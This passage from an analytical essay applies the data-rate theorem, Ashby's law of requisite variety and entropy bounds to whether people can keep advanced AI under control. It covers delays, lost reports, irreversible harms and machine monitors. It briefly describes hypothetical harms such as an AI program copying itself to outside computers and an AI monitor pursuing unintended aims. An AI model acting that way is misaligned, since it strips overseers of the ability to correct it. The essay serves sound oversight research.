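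A proof in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* (Kostina, Peres and colleagues, 2018) shows why the number of disturbances doesn't matter. Suppose R learns every disturbance in advance and can cancel them all. Then only the starting error is uncertain, and the system multiplies the range of that error by aⁿ over n steps. If R has M possible corrections at each step, it has Mⁿ sequences of corrections, so at least one sequence must deal with a range of final errors (a/M)ⁿ times as wide as the original range. If M is less than a, this width grows without limit. Ashby's counting bound has the same form, with aⁿ in place of the number of disturbances and Mⁿ in place of the number of responses.

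The number of possible errors matters if they grow independently. A system with three independent errors that grow by factors of 2, 4 and 1/2 at each step requires more than 1 + 2 + 0 = 3 bits per step. A hundred independent errors that each double at every step require more than 100 bits per step. Errors that fade by themselves add nothing to the minimum, however many there are.

Sahai and Mitter point out an exception for disturbances with very few possible values. If a is 4 and w is always +1 or −1, the observer can report which value occurred, so one bit per step is enough even though log₂ 4 is 2. The required rate can therefore fall below log₂ a when there are few possible disturbances, but it doesn't increase when there are many.

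The theorem makes the argument from speed more exact. If errors persist without growing, a is 1 and log₂ a is zero, so any positive rate of information is enough. One bit per step holds the error within 2W. If errors grow, the required rate depends on how quickly they double. A committee that meets daily and chooses one of eight responses supplies at most three bits a day, or 21 a week. That is far too little for an error that doubles every hour, which requires more than 24 bits a day, but ample for one that doubles every week, which requires only slightly more than one bit a week.

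These figures hold only if the equation describes the error well. Nobody has measured *a* for the effects of a general-purpose AI, and it may change as the AI finds new ways to act. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that human oversight is fast enough, but it does show that the number of actions available to an AI is the wrong quantity to compare with the human response rate.

### When the disturbances have no known limit

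The two-bit strategy also assumes that R knows W. For a new AI, overseers may not know how large the next disturbance could be. If R prepares for errors up to 2W and an error of 50W occurs, the true error falls outside the range the observer can report, and R's correction will be far too small.

Kostina and colleagues describe a way to handle this. When a is at least 1 but less than 2, R still needs only one bit per step. Most of the time, the bit shows whether the error is positive or negative. At intervals, it shows whether the error is still within the expected range. If the error is outside that range, R stops correcting and searches exponentially growing ranges until it finds the error, then returns to normal operation. For larger values of a, the observer needs one more message than the whole-number part of a, so three messages are enough when a is 2.

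Correcting errors after they appear keeps their average size finite as long as very large disturbances are rare enough. It doesn't keep every error below a fixed limit, and no regulator could if disturbances were unlimited in size, because a single disturbance may be larger than any limit the overseers choose.

*Input-to-state stabilization of linear systems under data-rate constraints* (2026) also does not assume that R knows a bound on the disturbance, but its method generally requires a higher data rate than the theoretical minimum. Overseers who don't know how large the surprises will be may therefore want more observation than the data-rate theorem requires.

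### Having a correction that works

With feedback, R doesn't have to identify the disturbance, but it still needs enough different corrective actions. The two-bit strategy uses four actions. If R received the same two-bit reports but could only add or subtract a single fixed amount, it would do no better than with one-bit reports.

The corrections also have to be strong enough to recover from a mistake, which can take more strength than normal conditions require. Suppose R can correct by at most 3W, which is enough as long as the error stays within 2W. If R misses one step, the error can reach 5W. At the next step, it doubles to 10W, and the strongest correction brings it down only to 7W. Even if the next disturbance helps by W, the error is still 6W, which is more than before. R can never bring the error back within 2W, even though it continues to receive perfect reports.

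The 2026 paper assumes that a suitable controller could stabilise the system if it had full information. The data-rate theorem likewise gives only the minimum information needed to use corrections that already exist. Neither covers cases where a correction is unavailable, such as when a company discovers a fault in its AI but has not kept an earlier version to restore.

R must also know what its corrections will do. Someone reversing a trailer for the first time often turns the wheel the wrong way and makes the angle worse. Similarly, retraining an AI to stop one kind of mistake may introduce another. The equation leaves out this difficulty because it assumes R always knows the exact effect of u.

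### Delay

A delay gives the error time to grow before R can do anything about it. Suppose R has been holding the error within 2W and then makes no corrections for ten steps. If a is 2, the old error doubles ten times, to 2,048W, and the new disturbances can add another 1,023W. The total is 3,071W. How much damage a gap does depends heavily on a:

| Growth factor a | Bound with one bit | Bound with two bits | Worst error after ten steps without correction, starting from 2W |
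|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33W | 1.14W | 2W |
| 1 | 2W | 1.33W | 12W |
| 1.5 | 4W | 1.6W | 229W |
| 2 | none | 2W | 3,071W |
| 3 | none | 4W | 147,622W |

The overseers can recover after the gap if they know how long it lasted and have strong enough corrections. With a = 2 and two bits per step, R needs twelve more steps to guarantee an error below 3W. The first correction may have to be about 4,600W, compared with 3W in normal operation.

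A constant delay has a similar effect. Kostina and colleagues prove that R needs no more messages per step than it would without the delay, but the error grows for longer before each correction takes effect. With the two-bit strategy and a delay of ten steps, the permanent bound on the error is 3,071W. An organisation that always learns about an AI's mistakes three months late may thus stop them from growing without limit, but only at a level nobody would tolerate.

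In some setups, delay also increases the information required for control. *Event-triggered stabilization of disturbed linear systems over digital channels* (2018) considers a sensor that transmits when particular events occur rather than at every step. Without disturbances, any positive transmission rate is enough to stabilize the system if the delay is small enough. As the delay grows past a threshold, the required rate rises and eventually exceeds the one in the data-rate theorem. Simulations with an inverted pendulum, which falls over unless something keeps correcting it, confirm this.

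### Errors that nobody observes

Random gaps in observation can do more harm than regular ones. Minero, Franceschetti and colleagues (2009), in *Data Rate Theorem for Stabilization Over Time-Varying Feedback Channels*, study links whose capacity varies unpredictably, including one that sometimes loses a report. Suppose a is 2 and every report that arrives is perfect. Each lost report lets the squared error grow fourfold. If the link loses a share p of reports at random, the average squared error stays finite only if 4p is less than 1, which means R must lose fewer than one report in four.

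If a perfect report arrived exactly every tenth step, R would lose nine reports in ten, but the error would still never exceed 1,023W. If the same share of reports were lost at random, long runs of missing reports would occur often enough to make the average squared error grow without limit. A modest inspection that always happens on schedule may therefore be more useful to overseers than a detailed one that staff skip when they are busy.

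Whether a finite average is good enough depends on the consequences of individual errors. Nair (2011), in *A Nonstochastic Information Theory for Communication and State Estimation*, notes that a telephone network can tolerate a few bad calls, but safety-critical control has to work every time. He therefore measures information by what a report rules out with certainty. In one of his examples, a channel delivers either the message (0 or 1) or a blank. Because either message could produce a blank, the guaranteed information is zero bits, however rare blanks are. If one report in a hundred were blank, Shannon's measure could reach 0.99 bits.

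For random channel errors, Sahai and Mitter find Shannon's ordinary capacity too optimistic a measure and the capacity for error-free communication too pessimistic. They propose an intermediate measure, anytime capacity, which depends on how strictly R must limit large errors. *Bounded State Estimation over Finite-State Channels* (2020) shows that under standard models of random channel errors, R cannot keep its estimate of a disturbed unstable system within a fixed distance of the truth with certainty. R can do so if the channel guarantees enough error-free communication. An incident-reporting scheme that nearly always works may therefore be good enough for ordinary software faults but not for a catastrophe.

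Sometimes the missing information never existed in a usable form. Ashby describes a railway signalman in a fog, who knows that there is fog but cannot tell where the trains are. A security hole in a program is even harder to notice, because the program may run normally until an intruder uses the hole. Until then, an error-controlled regulator has nothing to respond to. To find the hole earlier, somebody has to look for it directly, which is anticipatory regulation.

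### Harm that people cannot undo

Feedback relies on getting another chance after each error. Let L be the largest error from which the system can recover. To be sure of preventing permanent harm, R must keep the bound W/(1 − a/2^b) no higher than L. When a = 2 and b = 2 bits per step, L must be at least 2W.

If L is smaller than W, a single disturbance can do permanent harm before R has any error to correct. More bits, faster corrections and more reviewers won't help if correction starts only after the disturbance has arrived. This is the most serious objection to relying on error correction, and it doesn't depend on how many different things an AI can do, because one kind of action is enough to cause the harm.

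Overseers can define the acceptable set to include some temporary departures from the target. In one of Ashby's examples, a thermostat has a minute to bring the temperature back into range after something displaces it by 10°. Overseers of an AI could similarly accept some faults that people repair within a day, but this makes sense only for faults that people can repair.

Error correction is therefore much more likely to work for some harms from AI than for others. Several of the following cases come from Chin and colleagues' 2026 paper on loss of control, though the paper doesn't classify them this way.

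| Harm | What happens without correction | Can people correct it afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot gives customers wrong information about refunds | New mistakes keep occurring | Usually, by changing the system and paying the customers |
| AI-generated submissions flood a journal | The backlog grows | Largely, by changing how the journal accepts papers |
| Staff lose skills because they rely on AI | The loss builds up over years | Slowly, while somebody can still teach them |
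| A program copies itself to outside computers | The number of copies may double repeatedly | Perhaps at first, but less and less as it spreads |
| A developer publishes a dangerous model for download | Other people copy and modify it | No, because the developer cannot recall their copies |
| An AI helps someone to cause a deadly epidemic | The disease spreads | People can limit the spread but cannot bring back the dead |

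Error control suits the first two harms well. A company doesn't need to predict every wrong answer if it checks complaints and can change the chatbot. The loss of skills grows slowly, which leaves time to act, but it may go unnoticed because the AI keeps the work going. The copying program resembles the example where a is 2, except that the overseers also have to find the computers that hold the copies. In the last two cases, the overseers can respond to the consequences but cannot reverse the original event.

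An institution can sometimes correct the cause of a harm that is permanent for the person who suffers it. If an AI misses a tumour on a scan and the patient dies, the hospital can still change the system before the next patient's scan. Over many patients, error control may lower the rate of such mistakes considerably. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether the outcome, E, is defined as the hospital's error rate or as each patient's survival.

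Overseers can make feedback more useful by reducing W. A company might release an AI to 1% of its customers, or let it move only small sums of money, so that its first mistakes are small enough to survive. The overseers can then learn from those mistakes before giving the AI more freedom. But this works only for harms that can be kept small. If a developer publishes a model for just a hundred people, for example, copies may be on thousands of computers the next day.

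## What the entropy bounds limit, and by how much

Overseers can manage with far fewer responses than an AI has actions if they accept many outcomes, group disturbances together, and correct errors as they appear, but they may still have too few. Premise 5 treats any shortfall as a loss of control. How much a shortfall matters depends on what more information would have achieved and on whether the outcomes that remain possible are bad.

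### How much observation helps

*Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (Touchette and Lloyd, 2000) works out how much a controller, the paper's term for a regulator, gains by observing a system before acting on it. The system starts in state X, the controller takes an action C, and the system ends in state X′. This removes ΔH = H(X) − H(X′) bits of entropy.

An open-loop controller works like a hand brake. Its action doesn't depend on the state of the system, so I(X;C) is zero. A closed-loop controller uses an observation of the system to choose its action, and I(X;C) is the number of bits that the action carries about the starting state. The theorem is

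ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C),

where ΔH_open is the most entropy that any open-loop action can remove from any starting distribution. Each bit of information can raise this maximum by at most one bit.

A later paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, gives a proof in five steps.

1. Suppose the controller takes action c. An observer who knows this has learned something about the starting state, and H(X|c) is the uncertainty that remains.
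2. The controller now has the same effect as an open-loop controller that always takes action c on a system with this narrower range of starting states. It can remove at most ΔH_open, so H(X′|c) ≥ H(X|c) − ΔH_open.
3. Averaging over all the actions gives H(X′|C) ≥ H(X|C) − ΔH_open.
4. Someone who doesn't know which action the controller took is at least as uncertain about the result, so H(X′) ≥ H(X′|C).
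5. Therefore H(X) − H(X′) ≤ H(X) − H(X|C) + ΔH_open, and H(X) − H(X|C) is I(X;C).

The third step has the same form as Ashby's assumption about buffering, with ΔH_open in place of K. If k is the largest number of times any outcome occurs in a single column of a table, ΔH_open is log₂ k. It is zero in the nine-disturbance table. For tables like these, the theorem and Ashby's inequality give the same lower bound on the entropy of the outcomes.

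In a particular situation, one bit of knowledge may not help overseers remove exactly one bit of entropy. *Proof Explained*, an online guide to the theorem, describes a system whose state is a string of five binary digits. The controller names a string. If it names the right one, the system moves to 00000, and otherwise it moves to one of the other 31 strings at random.

Suppose only two starting strings are possible, and they are equally likely. A controller that knows which one occurred always names it and removes the one bit of uncertainty. A blind controller's best option is to name one of the two, which is wrong half the time, and the entropy rises from 1 bit to 3.48. One bit of knowledge therefore lowers the final entropy by 3.48 bits. When mistakes add a lot of entropy, information may make a difference much larger than its own size in bits. The theorem still holds because ΔH_open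 covers every starting distribution, including those in which the starting string is certain and a blind controller adds no entropy.

### Flipping a switch

Touchette and Lloyd's simplest example is a single bit that a controller can either leave alone or flip, an arrangement known as a controlled-NOT. The bit could be a light in another room that is equally likely to be on or off. If the controller cannot see the light, it can always flip the switch, never flip it or toss a coin, and the light will still be equally likely to be on or off, so its entropy stays at one bit. If the controller can see the light, it can flip the switch when the light is on and leave it alone otherwise. The light then always ends up off, so one bit of information has removed one bit of entropy.

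An unreliable sensor reduces both the information that the controller's action carries about the light and the entropy that the action removes. If the sensor is wrong 10% of the time, both fall to 0.53 bits, and the light ends up on 10% of the time.

By this measure, a sensor that is always wrong gives as good a result as a perfect one. Suppose the goal is to have the light off. With the wrong sensor, the controller flips the switch exactly when it shouldn't, so the light always ends up on. Its action still carries one bit of information about the starting state and removes one bit of entropy, so Touchette and Lloyd count the controller as optimal even though it always leaves the light in the wrong state.

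A controller may also fail to make full use of its information. In another game from *Proof Explained*, the string becomes 00000 if the controller names it correctly and otherwise stays the same. All 32 strings are equally likely, and the controller sees the first four digits and always guesses that the last is 1. It has four bits of information, but the entropy falls only from 5 bits to 2.83. ΔH_open is 1 bit in this game, so an observer who saw only the fall in entropy could infer that the controller had at least 1.17 bits, much less than the four it had.

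### Actions that need no information

If the controller could cut the power to the room, it wouldn't need to see whether the light was on, because the light would end up off either way. Touchette and Lloyd call an action dissipative if it sends many states to fewer states. They remark that the controlled-NOT requires information only because neither of its actions is dissipative. With a dissipative action available, ΔH_open is larger and I(X;C) can be zero.

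This exception covers some of the most useful responses to a misbehaving machine. Halting an AI is dissipative, and so is wiping an infected computer and installing a clean copy of its software. The technician who wipes the computer doesn't have to identify the infection. If there were 2²⁰ equally likely infections, the technician would remove 20 bits of uncertainty without learning which infection it was.

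The entropy that leaves the system has to go somewhere, usually into the surroundings as heat. Cao and Feito (2012), in *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems*, cite Landauer's principle, by which erasing one bit at temperature T takes at least k_B T ln 2 of energy, or about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Erasing a trillion bytes would in principle take less than a ten-millionth of a joule, so this limit is no obstacle to wiping a computer. In practice, though, the wipe may miss a copy of the software on another machine, and then the states that the technician meant to merge are still different.

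### A system that spreads by itself

The light stays as the controller leaves it, but some systems don't. Touchette and Lloyd's other example is the logistic map, a rule for producing a sequence of numbers between 0 and 1:

x(n+1) = r · x(n) · (1 − x(n)).

For many values of r close to 4, the sequence is chaotic, which means that two almost equal starting values soon lead to completely different results. Small differences grow by an average factor of 2^λ per step, where λ is the Lyapunov exponent in bits. When r is 3.7825, λ is 0.59 and the factor is about 1.5.

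The controller has to keep x close to 0.7356. At exactly this value x would stay put, but any small difference from it grows. Whenever x comes near the target, the controller makes a small change to r, using a method that Ott, Grebogi and Yorke published in 1990. Every value of r it can choose makes differences grow, so all of its actions add entropy. ΔH_open is therefore negative, about −λ. Just to stop the entropy from rising, the controller needs at least λ bits of new information about x at every step.

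Touchette and Lloyd tested this by simulation. With r set to 3.7825, they switched the controller on at step 50, and it held x near the target until they switched it off at step 150, when the instability returned at once. They also followed about 10,000 trajectories at a time for each of four targets, and compared how closely the controller held x with how accurately it measured x. Under the theorem, keeping x within an interval of width ε requires measurements accurate to within ε/2^λ. No simulated controller beat this limit. Controllers with readings rounded to a grid came close to it, while those with random noise in their readings did much worse.

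The 0.59-bit requirement is a minimum based on average growth. Very close to the target, differences grow by a factor of r − 2, or about 1.78, per step, so by the data-rate theorem a controller that keeps the system there needs about 0.83 bits per step.

The two examples differ in how long information stays useful. A controller that has turned off the light needs no more information unless somebody touches the switch. In the logistic map, even an accurate measurement is soon out of date.

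### Entropy does not measure safety

A system spread evenly over 2³⁰ safe states has 30 bits of entropy, and a system fixed in one bad state has none. An overseer who moved the system from that bad state to a random safe one would succeed completely while raising its entropy by 30 bits.

Touchette and Lloyd write that control requires more than limiting entropy, but that "the ability to limit entropy is a prerequisite to control". In their later paper, they add that quantities other than entropy may suit other purposes, and that in some applications, such as mixing, the aim is to increase entropy.

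Limiting entropy is a prerequisite for control only up to a point. If the outcome is always in an acceptable set of size a, its entropy cannot exceed log₂ a. Suppose that without regulation there would be 2⁴⁰ equally likely outcomes, of which 2³⁰ are safe. A regulator that guarantees safety must then reduce the entropy from 40 bits to at most 30, but it need not reduce it further.

Below that ceiling, entropy does not indicate how safe the outcomes are, because harmful outcomes can be as predictable as harmless ones. Judging whether overseers have lost control requires knowing how likely an acceptable outcome is.

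### The price of an acceptable outcome

Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli (2022) prove a bound that answers this in *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control*. Their robot receives sensor readings, chooses an action and earns a reward between 0 and 1. If the reward is 1 for an acceptable outcome and 0 for a bad one, the average reward is the probability of an acceptable outcome.

Let p₀ be this probability under the best blind policy, which uses one fixed response whatever happens, and let p be a higher probability that the regulator wants to reach. It then needs at least

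p · log₂(p/p₀) + (1 − p) · log₂((1 − p)/(1 − p₀))

bits of information about the disturbance. This is the price of raising the probability from p₀ to p. *On Bayes Risk Lower Bounds* (2014) contains an earlier result of this kind for statistical decisions, which compares the risk of error with and without data. *Proof Explained* lists as an open question whether achieving a given expected utility also requires a minimum amount of information. For utilities between 0 and 1, the bound for robots supplies such a minimum.

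Majumdar and his co-authors write about robots, but the proof applies equally to people overseeing an AI, with the AI's conduct as the disturbance, because it doesn't depend on what the regulator is made of. If someone shuffled the overseers' reports so that each day they received one from some other day, the reports would look normal but have nothing to do with what the AI was doing at the time. The overseers could do no better than if they had no reports, so their chance of an acceptable outcome would be at most p₀.

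The proof compares this arrangement with the real one using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures in bits how much two probability distributions differ. The divergence between true reports and shuffled ones equals the mutual information between the reports and the AI's conduct. Summarising data can never increase the divergence, a standard result called the data-processing inequality, and recording only whether the outcome was acceptable is one way of summarising it. The divergence between success rates of p and p₀, given by the formula above, therefore cannot exceed this mutual information.

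If the overseers of an AI have an even chance of an acceptable outcome with no information about the disturbance, they need at least 0.99 bits to raise that chance to 99.9%. In the nine-disturbance table, if all disturbances are equally likely and outcomes 0, 1 and 2 are acceptable, any fixed response works for three disturbances, so p₀ is one third. Certainty then requires 1.58 bits, which is exactly what the bold strategy uses. Going from one chance in a million to certainty requires 19.9 bits.

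| Chance of an acceptable outcome when blind | Bits needed for 90% | Bits needed for 99.9% | Bits needed for certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0.53 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 1 in 3 | 1.02 | 1.57 | 1.58 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.50 | 9.94 | 9.97 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 17.47 | 19.90 | 19.93 |

When success must be certain, the formula reduces to log₂(1/p₀). If all r disturbances are equally likely and the best single response handles m of them, then p₀ is m/r and the formula gives log₂(r/m), where r/m is the minimum number of responses needed to keep outcomes within an acceptable set.

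The information needed for success grows slowly as the chance of succeeding without it falls. If a blind guess becomes a thousand times less likely to succeed, the requirement rises by only about ten bits. A burglar who tries one random code on a six-digit lock has one chance in a million of opening it. The owner knows the code, which supplies the 19.93 bits the burglar lacks, and can open the lock in a few seconds. The burglar's difficulty is learning the code, since entering it is easy.

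The information required becomes enormous when very many independent things all have to go right. *Do-Divergence*, an online post, applies a similar argument to Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that sorts the molecules of a gas into one half of a container. A demon that couldn't observe the molecules would have all n of them on the chosen side with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so sorting them takes at least n bits of information. For a litre of air, that is more than 10²² bits.

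### What sets the blind chance

The information a controller needs depends on p₀, so it may be low even when the disturbances have a lot of variety. In one of Majumdar and colleagues' examples, a robot starts at random on one of the first four squares in a row of five. The third square is the goal, and the fifth is lava. The robot cannot move left from the first square, and it stays at the goal once it arrives. Moving left once and then right twice brings it to the goal from every starting square, so it can do well with no sensor. Similarly, a drone given the locations of the gaps between obstacles can fly through them with a very poor sensor.

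For an AI, halting is a blind policy of this sort. If halting works and "off" is acceptable, p₀ is 1 and safety requires no information from the overseers. People can also raise p₀ by training and testing the AI before it starts work. If they do this well, letting it run may give a high chance of an acceptable outcome. Training and testing also require information, but the overseers don't have to supply it again each time the AI acts.

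The bound holds for any policy, however well designed and however much computing power it uses. This helps defenders of the impossibility reading, because overseers who lack the necessary information cannot compensate by being wiser or thinking faster.

### When the price is too high

Suppose a committee can choose only one of eight responses to each action by an AI, and each response gives an acceptable outcome in at most one case in a million. The committee then succeeds in at most eight cases in a million, whatever it knows. In general, if each response succeeds with probability at most p₀, a regulator with M responses succeeds with probability at most M × p₀. Eight responses provide three bits, far fewer than the 19.9 that certain success requires in this example.

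The committee could do better if it were free to divide its effort unevenly. With an average of three bits per case, it could ignore six of every seven cases and use 21 bits on the seventh. It might then succeed in about one case in seven, which is still far from control.

Here the law of requisite variety does rule out control, because control requires more capacity than the committee has. If the blind chance were one in three, the same committee would have more capacity than certainty requires. The law thus sets how much capacity control requires, and premise 5 is false as a general statement. A regulator that falls short of complete regulation loses control only if it no longer has enough capacity to secure the outcome it needs.

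Having the capacity that the bound requires doesn't guarantee success, though, because the bound can be much too low. Suppose an AI makes 10,000 decisions a day. Each has one chance in 10,000 of being harmful, independently of the others, and the overseers must block every harmful decision and allow every harmless one. If they allow everything, they get the whole day right 37% of the time. By the formula, raising that to 100% requires at least 1.44 bits a day. But the overseers' responses have to identify exactly which decisions are harmful, which takes 14.7 bits.

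### The price of controlling advanced AI

A defender can accept all this and answer that controlling advanced AI takes more information than overseers can supply, because the chance of succeeding without any information may be tiny and the overseers have to supply more each time they act.

To argue that the blind chance is tiny, the defender can borrow an idea from *Measuring Optimization Power*, which measures how strongly a process has steered towards a result as log₂(1/q), where q is the chance that a random selection would be at least as good. In its example, even a trillion random rearrangements of a book's letters would not produce a play as good as Shakespeare's. Good futures may likewise be a tiny fraction of those a powerful AI could bring about. If so, having such an AI without knowing what it was doing would almost certainly end badly.

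But p₀ is the chance of success under the best fixed policy towards an AI that people have built, which may be much higher than the chance that a random future is good. Nobody has measured p₀ for advanced AI. Even if the defender is right, a low p₀ alone doesn't mean that overseers need a lot of information. If p₀ were 10⁻¹⁰⁰, certainty would require 332 bits, about as many as a computer normally uses to store 42 letters. Overseers who had to obtain this much only once might well manage it, provided they could find out which 332 bits they needed.

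The defender's case therefore rests mainly on repetition. Cao and Feito show that when a controller acts repeatedly on the same system, only new information reduces the entropy further. A report that repeats earlier ones adds nothing, so some oversight is less useful than it looks. But overseers also need no new information while the disturbance stays the same. In the nine-disturbance table, they can handle one disturbance that lasts for 30 days with 1.58 bits in all. If a new disturbance occurs at random every day, they need 47.5 bits. An AI that performs the same task in the same way is like the first case, and one that keeps inventing new methods is more like the second.

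Suppose an AI creates 1,000 new, independent situations a second, and its overseers want to be certain of success in each. If acting blindly would succeed one time in a million, they need at least 19,900 bits of information a second, far more than a committee could process. If acting blindly would succeed 99% of the time, the minimum is 14.5 bits a second. The AI creates new situations at the same rate in both cases, so anyone who argues from its speed that it cannot be controlled also has to show that its actions would usually be unacceptable without intervention.

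## Who supplies the regulator's variety

The regulator in Ashby's law of requisite variety can include machines, so the 19,900 bits a second don't have to pass through a committee, which couldn't process them. Premise 4, that humans must supply every response themselves, is an extra assumption, and Ashby rejected it in the last two chapters of the book in which he published the law.

### Amplifying regulation

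Ashby imagines a man whose electrical apparatus is subject to hundreds of voltage fluctuations a second, far more than he could correct by hand. He can choose from a manufacturer's catalogue that lists a television set, a mains stabiliser and a frequency changer. Choosing one of the three takes log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits. If he chooses the stabiliser, it will make far more selections over the next year than he made in choosing it.

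In another of Ashby's examples, a water bath needs 100 corrections a day, each of which either raises or lowers the temperature. That makes 36,500 one-bit selections a year. If the owner can make a thermostat by supplying 1,000 bits of design, the thermostat supplies about 36 times as many in its first year. Ashby calls this amplification and compares it to a crane, whose driver moves a lever while the engine lifts the load.

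Under the law, a regulator cannot magnify its own capacity directly, but it can get the extra bits from other sources, as the crane driver gets extra power from coal or oil. In a third example, twenty men cannot keep 2,000 rooms at a constant temperature and humidity by working the controls themselves, but they may be able to maintain 2,000 air conditioners. Each conditioner senses the air in its own room, so this information never passes through the men. In the entropy bound, R is now the men and the machines together, and I(R;D) includes everything the machines sense and act on.

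A regulator can have more capacity than whatever built it. Ashby points out that genes could not specify every response an animal will need, so in mammals they build a brain that learns most of its responses from the environment. He asks whether people could similarly make a regulator "of much more than human capacity" to deal with the ills of society. He evidently didn't think his law ruled this out.

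### Design and operation

Amplification works because people can supply variety at two different times. They use design-time variety to select which regulator to build, and the regulator uses operating variety to respond to disturbances.

Suppose a designer has to assign response 0, 3 or 6 to each row of the nine-disturbance table. There are 3⁹ = 19,683 possible strategies. If outcomes 0, 1 and 2 are acceptable, only the strategy in bold always works, so choosing it takes log₂ 19,683 = 14.3 bits. With equally likely disturbances, the finished regulator supplies 1.58 bits each time it acts. After nine disturbances it has supplied as many bits as the designer did, and after a million it has supplied about 1.58 million.

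The gain from delegating regulation depends on the same kinds of disturbance recurring. Ashby considers a bath that meets one of three disturbances at a time: a draught, sunshine or a cold object. A sequence of 400 disturbances can occur in 3⁴⁰⁰ ways, which is 634 bits, but a machine needs only three rules to handle them all. If a fourth kind of disturbance appears, somebody has to add a rule. People who delegate regulation therefore have to keep up with new kinds of disturbance, which may be much rarer than individual disturbances.

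A regulator that learns could handle some new kinds of event by itself. At best, people would instruct it once and never need to add anything, as in the LessWrong scenario where the questions end. But the less people specify, the more the regulator's behaviour depends on its training, its environment and chance.

### Beer's two remedies

Stafford Beer, a British theorist who founded management cybernetics, applied Ashby's law to organisations. Managers who face more variety than they can match can either amplify their own variety or attenuate (reduce) the variety that reaches them. Overseers of an AI could amplify their variety by hiring staff, writing rules for other people to apply or running software monitors. They could attenuate the AI's variety by restricting what it may do, or let a filter settle routine cases and pass on the unusual ones. Beer's model of an organisation includes alarms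 that go to higher management when performance departs from expectations and lower levels haven't corrected it in time.

The 100 reviewers in the earlier example can settle 5,000 of the 20,000 questions that a system sends them each day. If a filter settles the other 15,000, they can keep up. But if the filter gets one answer in 1,000 wrong, it will make 15 mistakes a day that no reviewer sees.

Restricting an AI, for example by cutting off its internet access, lowers H(D) in the entropy bound because the AI can then do fewer things. Filtering reports about it into a daily summary reduces what people have to read but doesn't change H(D). The summary is safe only if a machine or another person deals with the details it omits, or if those details don't matter.

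Beer also held that the varieties of managers, operations and environment tend to become equal whatever anyone does, and that organisations should arrange for this to happen with the least damage and cost. For example, a manager who receives 1,000 reports and has time for 100 will read only 100, but the organisation can decide which ones.

### How much people can supply

The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information a second. A fast typist, for example, makes about 10 keystrokes a second, and each letter of English text carries about one bit because readers can often guess it from the text before it.

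At this rate, a person could supply a year's corrections to Ashby's water bath in about an hour. Supplying the 19,900 bits a second required in the harder of the two earlier cases would take about 2,000 people working around the clock without wasting any capacity. The easier case requires 14.5 bits a second, which would take two people.

The estimate therefore supports the claim that people are too slow to supply every response that some systems require, but it doesn't limit what they can regulate through machines. A person who spends 160 hours designing a monitor could in principle put 5.8 million bits into it, and the monitor could work much faster than its designer.

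Anthropic reported in September 2026 that about 30,000 AI agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps) were running at once on one of its internal platforms. If one person divided 10 bits a second equally among them, each agent would receive 1.2 bits an hour, enough for roughly one yes-or-no decision. A thousand people could give each agent only a third of a bit a second.

But the number of disturbances that need separate responses depends on what the agents are doing, not just on how many there are. One instruction might be enough for all 30,000 if they were running versions of the same test, but the overseers would need far more if each agent were changing a different piece of important software. The figure makes it very unlikely that people approve every step, but it doesn't measure how well they control the results.

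### Human review at one company

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence of what happens when AI output outgrows human checking. It examines a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues usually review before merging it. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

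To estimate AI's effect on output, they compared each developer's monthly pull requests before and after the developer started using AI tools, relative to colleagues whose AI use didn't change in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at the level of use in April 2026. Without this adjustment, output per active developer slightly more than doubled. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them.

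The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so the average load per reviewer roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| a human review that included a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

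These figures imply that people reviewed more than twice as many pull requests as before, but that the number they did not review rose roughly ninefold. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. The company had reached the kind of balance that Beer described, partly through machines and partly through less thorough human review.

Thinner review isn't necessarily inadequate. If a reviewer approves 99 changes in 100, each decision carries at most 0.08 bits of information. That is enough if only one change in 100 is bad and the reviewer rejects the right one, but far too little if half the changes are bad. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes fell slightly, so there was no sign of a sudden drop in quality. He and colleagues warn that this measure misses defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain.

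The study compares developers on output, but its review figures are company-wide trends with no comparison group. They come from a single firm that did not limit spending on AI tools and could have merged less code or assigned more reviewers. The study shows that human review fell behind at a company that wanted more output, but not that this was unavoidable or that the company lost control of its software.

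### Whether the delegate can be trusted

The man with the catalogue supplied 1.58 bits and relied on the manufacturer for the rest. If the manufacturer had mislabelled the items, he might have received a television set instead of what he ordered. Ashby says the man depends on the manufacturer as a crane driver depends on a power supply. But unlike a power supply, an AI that regulates another AI might pursue aims its designers didn't intend.

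Ashby's account of selection shows where such a failure could arise. Several selectors can share a choice, as when a husband sets a maximum price for a car and his wife chooses the model. The later selectors need not know what the first wanted. Ashby mentions Roman generals who made many decisions themselves and left the rest to the flight of birds or the entrails of a sheep. If a designer supplied five of the 14.3 bits needed for the bold strategy and tossed coins for the others, the chance of getting the right regulator would be about one in 615. The remaining bits have to come from a source suited to the task.

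His example of genes and brains has the same weakness, because a regulator can have more capacity than its builder without serving the builder's purpose. The brain has far more capacity than the genes could have specified, but people have also used it to invent contraception, which does nothing to spread their genes.

A second AI can check the first, but it helps only if it catches faults the first one misses. Two monitors that each miss one fault in ten will together miss one in 100 if their mistakes are independent, and one in ten if they miss the same faults. Chin and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of businesses' use of large language models through APIs, and warn that failures in these services could affect many companies at once. Monitors built on the same few models may likewise share weaknesses.

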